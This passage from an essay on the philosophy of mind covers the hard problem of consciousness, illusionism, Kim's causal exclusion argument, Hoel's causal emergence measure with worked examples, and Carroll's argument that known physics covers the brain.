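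Broad was unconvinced, because even the smallest fragment we can cut off an organism might contain a huge number of similar microscopic structures. He was close to the truth, since both cells contain all of the embryo's DNA. Driesch had asked how an embryo could do something, and biologists answered him by finding the mechanism. Broad took seriously the possibility that the behaviour of living things could not be deduced from chemistry, but according to Chalmers he also held that being alive simply means behaving in certain ways. So even he would not have expected anything about life to remain unexplained once scientists had explained the behaviour.

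The history of vitalism is a warning to anyone who says that consciousness must be inexplicable because they cannot imagine a mechanism for it, but it is a much weaker objection to Chalmers, who assumes that scientists will find all the mechanisms and argues that a question would remain.

As another comparison, the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined someone who doubts that electromagnetic waves could explain light because they leave out its "luminescence". Chalmers answers that the only thing the wave explanation could plausibly leave out is the experience of seeing light. That experience was always part of the problem of consciousness, and physicists could reasonably leave it for later.

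Searle also mentioned electromagnetism, which had seemed to have no place in Newton's universe. Physicists tried for decades to explain it with Newton's mechanics, as the motions of a medium called the ether, but in the end they accepted electric and magnetic fields as basic, with their own laws. If consciousness followed this precedent, scientists would add laws connecting brains with experience to their list of basic laws, as Chalmers proposes.

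### Illusionism

Some philosophers defend in detail the view of Mermin's colleague, who told him that consciousness is an illusion. Dennett argued that if you subtract all the functions, meaning everything that a person's mental states enable them to do, nothing is left. Keith Frankish, a British philosopher, has defended a similar view since 2016 under the name *illusionism*. He accepts that people see colours and suffer, but thinks that when we look inward, our brains misrepresent these states as having private qualities that no physical description could capture. On this view, scientists would have to explain why people are so convinced that they have such qualities, which is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense.

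The best argument for illusionism starts from what we can expect physics to explain. Weinberg thought that scientists might one day explain everything George says about his feelings. They might also explain why philosophers write papers about the hard problem, by tracing their finger movements back to events in their brains. If this explanation never mentions experience as something beyond those events, the philosophers would have written the same papers whether or not they had any experience. Their conviction that they have experience would then be poor evidence that they do.

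Chalmers accepts that this might remove our reason for believing in *other* people's experience, if we had only their words and behaviour to go on. He denies that it removes each person's reason for believing in their own, because I do not infer that I am in pain from hearing myself complain. He also thinks Dennett's test of subtraction proves too little. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg suggested an analogy with colour, which has hue, saturation and brightness. Taking away the hue may leave nothing recognisable, but it does not follow that colour is nothing but hue.

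Searle had a simpler objection. A straight stick that looks bent in water is an illusion because the stick is one way and looks another. But if it consciously seems to me that I am in pain, then I am in pain. Illusionists reply that seeming need not be conscious. A faulty camera can record a white wall as yellow without experiencing yellow, and a brain might misreport its own states in the same way.

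Chalmers admits that the dispute usually comes down to intuition. In informal surveys, a large majority shared his intuition that there is more to explain than functions, even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. That puts the burden of proof on the illusionist but does not settle the matter, since most people's intuitions about physics have often been wrong.

If illusionists are right, an ideal reasoner could derive everything about consciousness from physics, because the part that seemed underivable does not exist. But even then, the remark to Mermin would not excuse a Theory of Everything that leaves consciousness unexplained. We would still need to explain why brains produce this particular illusion, and a physicist who knew only the particles and forces would be far from able to do that, as Anderson argued.

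### Pain as a brain process

Most physicalists think experience is real but is nothing beyond the brain. They compare the claim that pain is a certain brain process to the claim that water is H₂O. Chemists needed experiments to discover what water is, since thinking about the word "water" could not have told them, but water is not something extra that accompanies the H₂O.

On this view, we should expect an explanatory gap. It makes sense to ask why two different things always occur together, but not why Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were always in the same place, once we know they were the same man. Likewise, if pain and a brain process are one thing, there is no further fact about why they go together, and Levine's question has no answer because it falsely assumes they are two things.

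Chalmers replies that water is not a good parallel. An ideal reasoner who knew the position of every molecule could work out that the clear liquid in rain and lakes is H₂O. Since people call that liquid water, the reasoner could deduce that water is H₂O. People needed experiments only because they did not know the microscopic facts. The reasoner could also find the brain process that makes people cry out and rub their toes. But if pain is a matter of how something feels, finding that process does not show that it is pain.

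The identity would then be a principle that nobody can derive from anything more basic. Chalmers points out that elsewhere in science, only the fundamental laws are like that. He says that treating such a principle as an identity rather than a law is "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

The physicalist reply that Chalmers finds perhaps the most interesting traces the difficulty to the unusual way we think about our own experiences. Peter Carruthers, in *Consciousness*, argues that we have purely *recognitional* concepts of experience. We pick out a pain by recognising it when we have it, without describing what it does. Such a concept has no logical connection with any physical description, even if both refer to the same thing, so the gap would be between our concepts rather than in nature.

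We usually recognise a thing by a feature that it could lack or that something else could have. You know a neighbour by her face, and later you learn that she wrote a book you have read. You can discover this because her face is only one way to identify her. Chalmers argues that pain has no appearance separate from the pain itself, since anything that feels like pain is pain, and that this removes the usual explanation of how two such different concepts could refer to one thing. Defenders of the recognitional view say that this is what makes concepts of experience special. The dispute is open, and the identity theorist can appeal to simplicity, since a world with one thing is simpler than a world with two things and a law connecting them.

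The identity theory could therefore be right that physics fixes experience in the strong sense, because a thing cannot exist without itself. But if the identity is basic, an ideal reasoner who knew only the physics could not derive it, so physicalists of this kind agree with Broad about derivation.

### Caused by the brain but not reducible to it

Searle also thought that consciousness could not be reduced in the way other properties can. He held that it is *causally* reducible, because the behaviour of neurons fully accounts for it and for everything it does, but not *ontologically* reducible, meaning that it is not merely neurons firing. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) notes that he combined this view with the claim that mental states are large-scale properties of the brain, much as liquidity is a large-scale property of molecules.

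In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compared consciousness with heat to explain why it is irreducible. People once thought of heat partly in terms of how it feels. Physicists redefined it as the motion of molecules and treated the feeling as an effect that heat has on us. We could similarly redefine pain as a pattern of neural activity, but that would leave out how it feels, which is what interests us about pain. Searle concluded that consciousness is irreducible only because of how we choose to define things, and that its irreducibility implies nothing deep about nature.

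This accounts well for Broad's mistake about temperature. But physicists left the feeling of heat out of their definition without explaining it. A theory of the mind has to explain that feeling, because the task can't be left to another field.

Searle (2002), in *Why I Am Not a Property Dualist*, says that the behaviour of molecules causally explains an object's solidity, just as the behaviour of neurons causes consciousness. But the explanation of solidity also shows why the object must be solid. If its molecules stay in fixed positions and resist being pushed together, the object keeps its shape. Nobody can show in the same way why neurons must produce pain, so the comparison with ordinary matter also fails at an important point.

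Searle answered that scientific explanations do not always show that something must happen. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, doesn't show why masses have to attract each other. That is true, but Newton took his law as basic and did not derive it from anything else. If the link between neurons and pain is like that, it is a basic law too, and Searle's position becomes hard to tell apart from the one he rejected. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle's position is not substantially different from a dualism in which mental properties are distinct from physical ones and have no effects.

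That may be unfair to Searle, who denied that an irreducible property has to be something over and above the brain. But his analogy with liquidity shows only how a brain could be conscious although no neuron is. It gives no reason to think that anyone could derive consciousness from the neurons, whereas the emergence of liquidity is unproblematic because liquidity can be derived from the molecules.

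### Which side Anderson's essay supports

Every worked example in "More Is Different" is a structure or a behaviour. Ammonia inverts, some nuclei rotate like footballs, crystals are rigid and superconductors carry current without resistance. Physicists can now account for all of these with quantum mechanics, so they do not support the view that consciousness is strongly emergent, meaning that even an ideal reasoner could not derive it from physics.

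Cases like superconductivity do not show that consciousness is weakly emergent. Physics has explained many structures and behaviours, which is a good reason to expect that it can also explain those of the brain, including attention, memory and speech. That reason extends to experience only if experience is itself a structure or a behaviour. Dennett thought it was, Chalmers thinks it is not, and Anderson's essay does not argue for either view.

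Anderson later defined emergent phenomena as those that obey the lower-level laws but do not follow conceptually from them, which sounds like the identity theorist's account of pain. But once physicists had the concept of broken symmetry, they could connect the electrons with the behaviour of the metal. Everyone already has the concept of pain, and it has not helped anyone connect neurons with the feeling.

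Feinberg and Mallatt's idea that a large enough increase in complexity looks like a new quality also resembles Anderson's title. In the ammonia gas, however, physicists can calculate how adding molecules makes the two lopsided states distinct. Nobody has a similar formula that derives an experience from the number of neurons.

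## If physics fixes everything, does the mind do any causal work?

Pain seems to make people do things. Someone stubs a toe, and because it hurts they sit down, worry that the toe is broken and look for ibuprofen. But if physics fixes everything, the person's neurons, muscles and surroundings are already enough to account for all of this, and it is hard to see what the pain contributes.

Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019), a Korean-American philosopher, turned this worry into the *exclusion argument*, the best-known objection to the idea that the mind depends on the brain but is still a cause in its own right. The argument applies to any higher level of nature that has causes of its own, so it may also threaten Anderson's levels.

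### The exclusion argument

Let $M$ be the pain and $M^*$ the worry that follows it. The pain depends on a brain state $P$, and the worry depends on a brain state $P^*$. In the diagram, vertical lines mean "depends on" and arrows mean "causes".

```
M  - - - ? - - >  M*
|                 |
P  ------------>  P*
```

In *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* (2006), Kim argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the pain $M$ causes the worry $M^*$.
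2. The worry depends on $P^*$. Once the brain is in state $P^*$, the worry is there, whatever happened earlier.
3. So the pain can cause the worry only by causing $P^*$. To change a mental state, you have to change the brain state it depends on, which is why people take ibuprofen.
4. But the pain itself depends on $P$. If $P$ guarantees $M$, and $M$ is enough to bring about $P^*$, then $P$ is enough to bring about $P^*$.
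5. So $P^*$ already has a sufficient physical cause, and $M$ seems to have nothing left to do.

Step 3 requires *downward causation*, in which a higher-level state causes a lower-level one. The pain $M$ and its brain state $P$ occur together, unlike a match and the fire it starts, so step 4 doesn't make $P$ an earlier link in a chain from $P$ through $M$ to $P^*$.

Even if every action had two sufficient causes, pain would contribute nothing to $P^*$ that its brain state had not already contributed. Events do occasionally have two sufficient causes, as when somebody drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the house. But these are coincidences between independent processes, and pain and its brain state are not independent.

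Kim concludes that either $M$ is $P$, or $M$ causes nothing. Metapsychology's review of his 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*, quotes him as calling the causal relations from $M$ "only apparent". The shadow of a moving car is similar. Its position at one moment is a good guide to its position at the next, but the car causes both.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the problem as four claims that are each plausible but seem unable to be true together:

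| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Some events have mental causes | Epiphenomenalists, who think that mental states have no effects |
| Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (*causal closure*) | Interactionist dualists, who think that a non-physical mind affects the brain |
| Mental causes are distinct from physical causes | Reductionists |
| Apart from coincidences, an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time | Compatibilists, who think that mental and physical causes do not compete |

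Epiphenomenalism has consequences that are hard to accept. We do not blame someone in chains for failing to help a person who has fallen, and if decisions never moved anyone's limbs, we would all be in a similar position. It would also be odd that injuries hurt and food tastes good, since natural selection cannot favour a feeling that makes no difference to what an animal does.

Kim thought that his kind of reduction, which defines a thing by what it does, could preserve the causal role of part of the mind. If "pain" just means a state that tissue damage causes and that makes an animal avoid the source, then each instance of pain has exactly the effects of the neural state that plays this role, so the two don't compete as causes. But Kim did not think that such a definition could capture how pain feels. The exclusion argument therefore most threatens the causal role of the feeling, which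 Chalmers thinks is strongly emergent.

Chalmers's definition of strong emergence allows a property to have no effects on particles. Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, asks what the point of such a property would be if it brought no new causal powers. That is a good question for anyone who wants emergence to explain how minds affect the world, but it does not refute Chalmers, since a property can exist without bringing new causal powers.

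### Anderson's levels and the threat to chemistry

Anderson wrote that new laws appear at each level of complexity. If he had meant that the large-scale state of a superconductor pushes electrons around in addition to what the electrons and atoms do to one another, Kim's argument would apply to that state as it does to pain. Some people read him this way. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), cites "More Is Different" as an example of the view that some large-scale laws are irreducible even in principle and that physics is therefore not causally closed.

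But Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and his examples do not need separate causes. The locked phase of a superconductor is an arrangement of its electrons. When one physicist says that the phase keeps the current flowing and another calculates the current from the electrons, they are describing one cause in two ways. Anderson's argument requires only that the description in terms of the phase makes the lack of resistance easy to understand, while the calculation from the electrons does not.

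Kim suggests a similar solution at the end of *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999). Levels, he says, might be levels of concepts and descriptions rather than of properties in the world. We could then explain a lower-level event by a cause described in higher-level terms, although the same cause would also have a lower-level description. This gives up real downward causation but keeps downward *explanation*, which Kim says may be all we should care about.

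Kim accepted that a whole can do things its parts cannot. His one-kilogram vase, if it fell from a second-floor window, would scatter molecules in the air and on the pavement in a way that no part of it could, because no part has a mass of one kilogram. In the exclusion argument, he compares the pain with the whole pattern of activity in the brain, not with any single neuron, so the argument is compatible with the claim that more is different.

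Many philosophers suspect that the argument proves too much. Genes, volcanoes and bank runs depend on physical states just as pains do, so they would seem to cause nothing either. Atomic causes would replace chemical ones, and particle causes would replace atomic ones. If matter had no smallest parts, this replacement would never end, and nothing would cause anything.

Kim replies that properties like these are reducible. If a gene is whatever transmits a certain hereditary trait, and a stretch of DNA does so, then the gene's effects are the DNA's effects. The objection would be strong if chemistry and biology were irreducible, but quantum mechanics explains ammonia's behaviour, which is a good reason to think they are reducible. Kim's reply does mean, however, that if people and octopuses realise a state such as pain in different ways, that state has no single set of causal powers.

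Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, disputes an earlier step in Kim's argument, the assumption that there is a tension between saying that an earlier event caused a state and saying that something present now fixes it. One of Kim's examples is a sculptor whose blows make a piece of marble beautiful *by* giving it a certain shape. Campbell challenges Kim's use of such examples and draws on Kim's own work on explanation to argue that there is no such tension.

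Campbell may be right that the sculptor's blows and the marble's shape do not compete to explain the marble's beauty, but this would help only with the effects of mental states on other mental states. Pain also seems to make a person's hand move, which is a physical event. So Kim can still ask what the pain adds to the brain state that moves the hand.

### Red and scarlet

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, including enough to bring the effect about but no irrelevant detail. He imagined a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at anything red, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked if it had been crimson, so its being red is a better candidate for the cause.

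Suppose you pull your hand away from a hot pan. The exact pattern of firing in your brain was enough to make you do it. But if a few neurons had fired a millisecond later, you would still have been in pain and still have pulled your hand away. The pain therefore fits the effect better than the exact pattern, which includes details that made no difference to whether you moved.

Which cause is proportional depends on the effect someone wants to explain. The pain is a good answer to why your hand moved away, but the exact brain state is the better answer to why your motor neurons fired in exactly that order. Yablo's reply therefore shows that the higher-level cause can be the right one to cite, even though each physical detail still has a physical cause.

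Red and scarlet do not compete as causes because being scarlet is a way of being red, as anyone who understands both words can see. Pain and the brain state avoid competition in the same way only if having those neurons fire is a way of being in pain. This is plausible if a state counts as pain because of what it does. It is much less obvious for the feeling of pain, because even perfect knowledge of the nerves does not seem to reveal it, as Broad argued about smells.

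Jessica Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has developed a related reply since 1999. She holds that a higher-level state can have some but not all of the causal powers of the state it depends on. Suppose a second pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things. Being scarlet gives the triangle the power to make both Sophie and Alice peck, while being red gives it only the power to make Sophie peck. The two properties have different powers, so they are distinct. But when Sophie pecks, only one power is at work, and both properties share it, so her peck is not caused twice.

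| | Makes Sophie peck | Makes Alice peck |
|---|---|---|
| Being scarlet | Yes | Yes |
| Being red | Yes | No |

Wilson's account is probably the best answer to Kim for someone who thinks that mental states are real, are distinct from physical states and have effects. It also fits multiple realisability, because two brains could differ in many of their powers and still share the ones that matter for pain. But all the powers come from the physical state, so the account would not be enough if Anderson's levels needed causal powers that physics does not supply.

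It also works for experience only if the feeling of pain consists of having certain causal powers. If a state could have all those powers without feeling like anything, the powers would explain the behaviour, and the feeling would still have no causal role.

### Top-down causation

Other writers defend downward causation directly. In 1969 the neuroscientist Roger Sperry compared the mind's influence on nerve impulses to a wheel carrying its atoms along as it rolls downhill, and to an eddy carrying drops of water in a stream.

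Kim pointed out that these examples could mean two things. If the wheel's motion now causes its atoms to move as they are moving *now*, the account is circular, because the wheel's motion consists of the motion of its atoms. If the wheel's motion now causes its atoms to be somewhere else a second later, the account is not circular, but this is ordinary causation, as when someone walks to the kitchen and takes their cells along. One can then ask whether the state of all the atoms now is enough to account for where they will be.

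George Ellis, a South African cosmologist, has the most detailed modern theory of *top-down causation*. One of his main examples is a computer. If a chip runs a chess program and then a tax program, different transistors switch on and the currents change, although the laws of physics stay the same. Ellis concludes that the abstract program determines where the electrons go. In a 2020 paper he argued that particle physics is not causally complete by itself in computers or living things.

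He is right that the laws alone do not determine the currents. But even Weinberg's grand reductionism allowed for initial conditions, and physicists also include *constraints*, such as the walls of a container. When someone loads the chess program, they change the charges in the computer's memory. Those charges affect the voltages on the transistors, which affect the electrons. An ideal reasoner who knew every charge in the morning and in the afternoon could predict the different currents without knowing that either pattern was a program.

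Constraints work in the same way. A bead on a curved wire does not fall straight down, as it would without the wire. Somebody who writes an equation for the bead alone has to add the shape of the wire from outside:

$$\text{next state of bead} = f(\text{bead}, \text{wire}) .$$

But the wire also consists of atoms, and the force that keeps the bead on it comes from those atoms. With both included, there is a single rule for the whole:

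$$\text{next state of (bead, wire)} = F(\text{bead}, \text{wire}) .$$

Ellis emphasises that constraints in living things change over time. A channel in a nerve cell's membrane, for example, opens and closes and so controls which ions can pass. This complicates the equation for the ions, but the channel is a molecule whose changes of shape also have physical causes. If one counts the whole system and its surroundings, no one has shown that top-down causation in these cases adds anything to the laws, the initial conditions and the constraints.

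Ellis's examples do show why physics alone explains a computer poorly. We can explain briefly why the memory contains *this* pattern by mentioning chess and a programmer. An explanation in terms of particles would have to include the programmer's brain and much of its history, and nobody could find chess in it without already having the concept.

Carroll's blog post *Downward Causation* (2011) describes downward causation as an attempt to give some "oomph" to the claim that higher levels do not simply derive from lower ones. He says it is not clear what it would even mean for the higher level to be truly independent. On a Foundational Questions Institute forum, a commenter wrote that higher levels decide what to do and lower levels carry out the work. Hoel raised a similar question in reply, asking what the deciding consists of if the lower levels do the causal work.

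### What interventions reveal

Kim's argument assumes that causes do work and that there is only a limited amount of work to do. The American philosopher James Woodward instead models causation on experiments. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ from outside, without affecting $Y$ by any other route, would change $Y$.

On this account, pain has effects. Suppose doctors relieve the pain of a sprained ankle with a drug, a cold pack or hypnosis, and each time the patient stops limping. The methods act on the body differently, but they all relieve the pain. Researchers ordinarily use this kind of evidence to establish a cause.

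But nobody can change the pain ($M$) without also changing the brain state ($P$), so the change in $P$ might be what stops the limp. Philosophers call an intervention that changes two things at once "fat-handed". Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, raises this problem for interventionist accounts of higher-level causes.

Woodward replies that it makes no sense to demand that experimenters hold $P$ fixed while they change $M$. A person's total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of several kinds, and nobody could change the total while keeping every kind the same. He argues that experimenters should hold fixed only the things that could vary independently of $M$.

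This is a sensible rule for scientists, but it means we can't use the account to answer Kim's question about experience. If the feeling of pain were an idle by-product of $P$, every treatment that removed the feeling would also remove $P$, and the limp would stop. The results would be the same if the feeling did make a difference, so an idle feeling would pass Woodward's test for being a cause.

Dewhurst therefore thinks that interventionism supports causal explanations at higher levels, not new causal powers. Woodward's defenders can reply that causal power in Kim's sense is an obscure idea that science does not need. Raatikainen (2018) argues that the exclusion argument does not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. For example, if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, the exact brain state is often a poor candidate, because the person would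 also have limped if that state had been slightly different.

### Effective information

Hoel thinks the question about higher levels has a mathematical answer. In 2013, he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created integrated information theory, proposed a theory of *causal emergence*, in which a large-scale description of a system can contain stronger causal relationships than a complete small-scale one. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) brought the theory to a wide audience and set it against the exclusion argument. If the higher level does more causal work than the lower one, Kim's reason for assigning all causal work to the lowest level seems to disappear.

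Their measure, *effective information*, relies on interventions because observations can mislead. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel points out that June swimwear sales could predict July air conditioner sales, although selling more swimwear would not sell any air conditioners. To avoid this problem, an experimenter puts the system into each of its $n$ possible states equally often and records what happens next.

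Each state then has an *effect*, which is a list of probabilities for the next state. Averaging all the lists gives the mean effect. Effective information, as defined by Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, is the average divergence of each state's effect from the mean effect. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all the starting states, then

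$$EI = \frac1n \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j} .$$

Effective information is measured in bits. A light switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off has 1 bit, and a dial with 256 settings that each give a different brightness has 8 bits. If every state leads to the same result, or to a completely random one, there are 0 bits, because the starting state makes no difference.

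Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it goes to one of those three at random, but once in D it always stays there.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean effect | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For A, B and C, the divergence from the mean effect is $\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/4} = 0.415$ bits. For D, it is $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits. The average is

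$$EI = \frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Next, we can group A, B and C into a single state G. The system always goes from G to G and from D to D. An experimenter now puts the system into G half the time and into D half the time. The mean effect gives G and D probability 1/2 each, so both divergences are $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and the effective information is 1 bit. The two-state description has more effective information than the four-state one, although it leaves out which of A, B and C the system is in.

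The gap can be much larger. With 100 states, 99 of which move at random among themselves, the full description has about 0.08 bits and the grouped one still has 1. A gap can also occur without randomness. Hoel found 2.43 bits for the full description of a deterministic network of six logic gates and 3 bits for a grouped one, because many of the 64 states had the same effects.

Hoel compares the result with sending messages over a noisy line. If the line scrambles three letters among themselves but transmits a fourth correctly, the sender can treat the first three as one symbol and reliably send "yes" or "no". In his view, a higher-level description similarly makes better use of a causal structure than the lower-level description does.

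### The choice of weights

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017) that the gain is an artefact of how Hoel weights the states. Setting A, B, C and D equally often puts the system into G three-quarters of the time, but for the grouped description Hoel puts it into G only half the time. Hoel therefore changes the experiment as well as the description.

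One can check this by using the same experiment for both descriptions. If G occurs three-quarters of the time, the grouped description has $\frac34\log_2\frac43 + \frac14\log_2 4 \approx 0.81$ bits, the same as the full one. If the experimenter instead sets A, B and C one-sixth of the time each and D half the time, G occurs half the time and both descriptions have 1 bit.

| How often the experimenter sets A, B, C, D | Information in the full description | Information in the grouped description |
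|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions score the same within each row. Hoel gets causal emergence by comparing the full description in the top row with the grouped one in the bottom row. Aaronson adds that when the weights match, the full description can never score lower than the grouped one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group, but not the reverse.

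Hoel replies that the weights should not match. If they did, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "on" and how many as "off", which has nothing to do with how engineers or electricians think about causes. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, justifies equal weights in the usual way, as the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information about the states.

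That is a good defence of giving equal weights to each model taken separately. It does not show that the grouped level has more influence on the world, since both rows of the table describe the same system. Aaronson accepts higher-level causes in the ordinary sense. He thinks that physics determines the behaviour of the particles in his nose, or at least the probabilities, and also that he scratched his nose because it itched. He sees no conflict between these two claims, though he sets aside the hard problem of consciousness.

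Dewhurst reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Putting the system into G means putting it into A, B or C, so every intervention on the grouped level is also an intervention on the full one, and only the description differs. But he thinks Hoel has provided a useful formal way to tell when a higher-level description will serve people better. He connects this with Dennett's idea of *real patterns*, objective regularities that can be described more efficiently at a higher level.

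### Hoel's revised theory

Comolatti and Hoel (2022) tested whether the result depends on effective information in particular. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, they found gains at the higher level with many other measures and several ways of choosing interventions. They conceded that there is no overall gain in effective information when each state is weighted by how often it actually occurs.

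Hoel's 2025 revision builds on two ideas that he finds in nearly all measures of causation. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that the effect follows when the cause is present, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect does not occur without it. The exact positions and speeds of all the particles in a room are sufficient for a thermostat to read 20 °C but not necessary, since countless other arrangements would give the same reading. The room's temperature is both sufficient and necessary. This combination is close to Yablo's idea of proportionality.

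Hoel gives each description a score between 0 and 1, which is highest when every state has one certain effect that no other state shares. With equal weights, this score is the effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, the most that a description with $n$ states could have. He then groups the states step by step and credits each level with whatever it adds. For the four-state system, the steps are:

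| Description | Effective information | Score | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A and B together, C, D | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C together, D | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

The higher level no longer excludes the lower one, as it awkwardly did in the original theory. Each level contributes a share, and Hoel considers a system more complex if several levels contribute substantially. He regards each description as a cross-section of one larger object.

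Hoel says that the new theory no longer needs equal weights to find causal emergence, and in the four-state case he is right. If A, B, C and D each occur a quarter of the time, G occurs three-quarters of the time, and the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But both descriptions now carry the same 0.81 bits, and the score doubles only because those bits are divided by 2 for four states and by 1 for two states. The grouped description uses its states more efficiently, but it does not identify any influence that the full description misses.

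The grouped description also loses detail, which neither score measures. Someone who knows only that the system is in G has a one-in-three chance of guessing its exact state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later researchers have therefore also required the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. The four-state example would fail a strict version of this test.

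Hoel acknowledges a more basic limit. If every small-scale state has one certain effect and no two states share an effect, the lowest level already has a score of 1, and no grouping can improve on it. Leaving aside the randomness of quantum measurements, the known laws of physics meet these conditions for an isolated system, because they never take two different states to the same state. The uncertainty that a higher level reduces comes from describing only part of the world, such as a neuron in a noisy brain, without the details of its surroundings.

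Hoel replies that only a model of the whole universe could remove all such uncertainty, and that such a model would contain no causes, since nobody could intervene from outside. If that is correct, it undermines Kim's claim that all causation happens at the lowest level. But it doesn't give the mind any extra power over particles, because the higher-level causes would belong to partial descriptions of the universe, as Anderson's concepts do.

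Hoel's measures also cannot distinguish a feeling that does causal work from one that does none, because they depend only on the probabilities with which one state follows another. If two systems had the same probabilities, and only one of them felt pain in state G, both would get the same score.

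## Would strong emergence of consciousness conflict with known physics?

Anderson thought that new concepts appear at each level of complexity while the fundamental laws stay the same. Some philosophers go further and think consciousness involves new fundamental laws. Many physicists reply that we already know the laws for the particles in a brain, and that these laws account for the particles' behavior without any added influence from consciousness.

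### From Mill to Broad

John Stuart Mill drew the distinction behind this view in 1843. When two forces act on an object, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. A pull of 3 newtons north and a pull of 4 newtons east combine into a pull of 5 newtons in a direction between them. But the properties of water do not look like any sum of the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. Mill thought that such effects follow laws of their own, which supplement the basic laws of physics without replacing them. G. H. Lewes called these effects "emergent" in 1875. In 1920 Samuel Alexander wrote that investigators should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", because they have no explanation.

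C. D. Broad gave strong emergence its most developed form in 1925. He distinguished *intra-ordinal* laws, which connect things at the same level, such as one chemical with another, from *trans-ordinal* laws, which connect one level with the next. Trans-ordinal laws have the form "whenever A, B and C stand in arrangement R, the whole has property P". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Broad's statement that the parts and their arrangement "completely determined" such a property. He nevertheless thought that even an ideal reasoner could not deduce it from how the parts behave in other arrangements, and the smell of ammonia was one of his examples. Broad accepted that this would leave the sciences much less unified. Anderson also arranges the sciences in a hierarchy, but none of his examples needs a trans-ordinal law.

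In the standard history of British emergentism, published in 1992, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin took the emergentists to believe in *configurational forces*, which act on particles only when the particles have a certain arrangement. For example, such a force might act on an atom in a living cell but not on the same atom in a rock. McLaughlin found nothing incoherent in this idea, but he concluded that it had no evidence left once quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds without such forces. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* agrees that emergentism is coherent, but adds that a view can be free of contradiction without describing a genuine possibility.

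In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute the history. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and they note that Niels Bohr thought biologists had to accept life as an elementary fact. In their view, the movement collapsed under philosophical criticism, such as Stephen Pepper's 1926 argument that emergentism turns into either materialism or dualism. But they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that configurational forces are not real, and that claim matters more for consciousness than why people abandoned emergentism.

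Seifert (2022), in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*, reports that some philosophers still defend strong emergence for molecular structure. Calculations that recover ammonia's pyramidal shape from its electrons and nuclei weaken their case.

### New laws for consciousness

Chalmers applies Broad's idea to consciousness alone. He proposes additional basic laws, which he calls *psychophysical laws*. Nobody knows what they are, but they would have the form "any system in physical state S has experience E".

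Since Chalmers separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, a view can include either, both or neither:

| | Particles always move as physics predicts | Particles sometimes move differently |
|---|---|---|
| No new basic quality | Physicalism | Configurational forces in chemistry or biology |
| Experience is a basic quality | *Epiphenomenalism*, in which experience has no effects, and *panpsychism*, in which matter has experience at its most basic level | *Interactionism*, in which experience changes what happens in the brain |

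In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) uses "strong emergence" only for kinds of emergence that are incompatible with physicalism. She holds that a strongly emergent property has a causal power that its physical base lacks, so an experience without effects would not be strongly emergent by her definition, though it could be by Chalmers's. Physicists who say that strong emergence contradicts physics usually have new causal powers in mind, so their objection is mainly to interactionism.

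### The equations for the brain

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the most detailed case. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The *Core Theory* consists of the standard model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. It includes an equation for how any collection of particles and fields changes over time.
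2. The theory applies as long as gravity is weak and the particles exchange less energy than a certain limit. Experiments have confirmed it up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts.
3. Chemical and electrical processes in living things involve less than $10^2$ electronvolts, so brains are well within this range.
4. The theory therefore predicts what the particles in any brain will do, apart from the element of chance in quantum measurements. If consciousness makes them do anything else, the theory is wrong about brains.
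5. Nothing shows that it is wrong about brains.

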